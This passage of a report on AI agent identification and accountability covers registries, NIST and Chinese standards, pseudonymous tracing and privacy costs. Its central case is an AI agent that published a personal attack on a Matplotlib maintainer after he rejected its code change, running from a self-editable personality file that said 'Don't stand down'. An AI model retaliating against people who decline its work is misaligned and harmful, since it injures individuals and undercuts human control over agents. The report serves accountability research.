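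The identifier must also lead to somebody who can answer for the agent. In Chan and colleagues' basic design, the company running the agent could make that link through its customer accounts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for a register modelled on company law. Basic registration would give an agent a number, while a fuller version would record who is responsible for it, what it does and which data it can use. People who registered would get some legal protection. *Law at the Speed of AI* itself proposes linking every registered agent to a named legal person.

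Tracing an agent to a person is harder when agents create other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers precise enough to distinguish two otherwise identical agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent's credentials should expire and that the agent should be unable to pass them on.

### Standards in 2026

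NIST, the US standards agency, is at an early stage of work on agent identity. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out ideas for a possible project. NIST (2026) asked for comments by 2 April on how to identify agents, control what they may do and keep evidence of what they did. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a notice for a November talk about a planned demonstration, reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. In mid-November, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), still called the project "potential" and was collecting comments.

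Much of the technology for tracing agents already exists. NIST's *Back to the Future* recommends giving each agent its own credentials, tied to the person or system operating it, and names existing standards that companies can use for this. Many people now give an agent their own password, so a website's records cannot show whether the person or the agent acted. Consumers' agents and agents on personal computers most need tracing when a stranger causes harm. NIST expects more difficulty with consumers' agents, which a business does not control and may not be able to tell from human visitors. Agents on personal computers are also hard to keep in a central register.

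China has moved faster. In June 2026 its market regulator published a seven-part national standard for connecting AI agents, which includes identity codes, according to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). A separate national system for linking agents to verified people was due to open in the third quarter of 2026. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), who work for the organisations building that system, say in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* that no law requires anyone to use it.

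### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing graphs, which is downloaded about 130 million times a month. He rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands the change to be involved. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The AI Incident Database has a copy of his account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of several posts on his blog.

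The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install without registering. Shambaugh wrote that it was "impossible" to find out whose computer it was running on. He had no way to do so, but a court might have been able to trace the owner through the agent's account on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. GitHub might have had an email address and login records.

According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator came forward anonymously several days later and called the agent a social experiment. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the operator's own data. The operator had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running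 for six days afterwards.

Shambaugh had asked anyone who claimed to run the agent to prove it by posting a secret code from one of its accounts. The operator's statement appeared on the agent's blog. This is good evidence that whoever wrote the statement controlled the agent, but it does not identify that person. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location and kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt.

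The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the deployers as "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun" and MJ Rathbun itself, although an agent cannot be held accountable for harm. It lists the developers as OpenClaw and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. OpenClaw's role is clear, but Moltbook's is less clear because the operator said only that the agent had spent some time there early on. The record does not name the companies whose models wrote the agent's text, so it covers the parties easiest to identify and may leave out more important ones.

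### Which records would explain the attack

Knowing the operator's name would not show whether the operator ordered the attack. Shambaugh personally estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without being told to, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. He relied partly on the agent's GitHub activity, which showed it working day and night for 59 hours and publishing the attack eight hours in. That pattern makes a human author unlikely, but an operator could have sent one instruction and left the agent to run.

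Ezell and colleagues say investigators need timestamped activity logs containing the agent's instructions, the user's messages, any text the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions. They also need the exact version of the model, a history of changes to the system, and details of the tools the agent used, including whose login gave it access. Ezell and colleagues want the companies that develop and run agents to keep these records for a set period, and longer for riskier uses such as financial decisions. Public incident reports would contain only edited versions of the records, and investigators could ask for the rest.

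| Evidence in the Matplotlib case | Who probably had it | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| The file defining the agent's personality | Operator | One version, with no history of changes |
| The operator's messages | Operator and model companies | A few that the operator chose to quote |
| Models and versions | Operator and model companies | Nothing specific |
| The agent's written reasoning | Operator or model companies, if anyone kept it | None |
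| Actions on GitHub | GitHub | Times, comments and code changes |

The personality file included the line "Don't stand down" and told the agent to push back against bullying. The operator did not know when that line had appeared, and the agent could edit the file itself. An earlier version of the file could show whether a human wrote the line. But the operator had put the agent together at home, so they were best placed to keep that evidence and also had the most reason to hide it.

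### Would an identifier have helped?

An identifier that said only "AI agent" would have added nothing, since Shambaugh already knew he was dealing with one. With an identifier that included the operator's contact details, he could have asked the operator to stop the agent on the first day instead of appealing to the public. GitHub could have suspended the account without an identifier, but one that other websites recognised might have kept the agent from continuing elsewhere. If every model company had received the same identifier, their separate records could also have been combined.

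The identifier would have revealed the operator only if it had been linked to a verified person and GitHub had required it. Even then, the operator could have opened an ordinary human account and let the agent use it. To prevent that, GitHub would have needed either a reliable way to detect agents or an identity check for everyone.

Voluntary identifiers could also increase accountability bias, as watermarks can, if large companies adopted them and fraudsters with home-made agents did not.

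### What tracing costs other people

Checking everyone's identity would affect many people who have done nothing wrong. The US Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), partly because their authors may fear retaliation. An employee who uses an agent to send a journalist evidence of fraud has the same fear, and the retaliation may include legal action by the employer.

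An identifier can expose a person even if it contains no name. One example, from He and colleagues, is an agent that books one household's appointments, which reveals whose agent it is. For a woman hiding from a violent former partner, a list of those appointments could be more dangerous than her name. Chan and colleagues compare the risk to that of cookies, which let companies follow a person from one website to another.

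A database that links agents to people would also be a target for hackers. South Korea required users of large websites to verify their identities before posting comments. In 2011 hackers took the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular services, and the country's Constitutional Court struck the rule down the following year. A stolen identifier could make an innocent person look guilty, so Chan and colleagues say investigators should not treat an identifier as conclusive evidence. They also warn that people who run their own agents could be shut out of websites or forced to use a large company's service.

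They propose asking for identifiers only where an agent could do serious damage, such as when it makes large payments or contacts people, and letting agents without identifiers use other services. This would protect most ordinary users and could help against scam calls. It would have done little for Shambaugh, because the case for anonymity is strongest for activities like publishing a blog post.

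### Pseudonyms that an authority can open

Another approach is to verify who owns an agent without giving the owner's name to the websites it visits. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes doing this with a cryptographic check that the owner is a real legal person. This helps a victim only if someone can later recover the name.

In the Chinese system, a person proves their identity once to the Ministry of Public Security, partly with a face scan. The ministry gives a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, a government body that links the number to the person's agents. A website receives only proof that a verified person is behind the agent. To identify that person, a legal authority must get the number from the Center and then take it to the ministry. A thief or corrupt official at either institution would get only half of the link between the agent and the person.

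He and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their system. Both bodies belong to the same state, and nothing technical stops it from ordering them to cooperate for an improper reason. The system does not notify the person traced. Nobody can check a whole trace, because the two bodies keep separate logs. Officials might begin with serious crimes and later use the system for minor ones. They admit that a design in which several independent parties must each supply part of a cryptographic key would resist abuse better, although the state would probably choose those parties too.

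In the United States, by contrast, somebody who sues an anonymous speaker can ask a judge to order a website to reveal the speaker's name. Many courts, following the 2001 New Jersey case *Dendrite*, first require the plaintiff to try to notify the speaker and to give some evidence that the claim is sound. This gives the speaker a chance to object, but a lawsuit is expensive, and a schoolgirl depicted in a fake nude or a pensioner who has lost $2,000 may never bring one. The Chinese design does not let victims trace anyone themselves either, so they depend on an authority to take up the case.

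Neither model works well when the offender is abroad. He and colleagues say that agent identities do not carry over from one country to another, and argue that countries with strong courts should refuse tracing requests from countries without them. Refusing these requests protects dissidents but could also protect scammers. They also expect a black market in verified identities, as has happened with other real-name systems. A trace would then lead to the person who sold their identity, and one person who passed the face scan could register any number of agents.

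Nobody has yet measured whether such a system catches or deters many offenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether agent identifiers would work at scale. If the government allows it, He and colleagues plan to publish how often authorities trace an agent. They caution that a count of zero could mean the system deters misuse or that few people have signed up.
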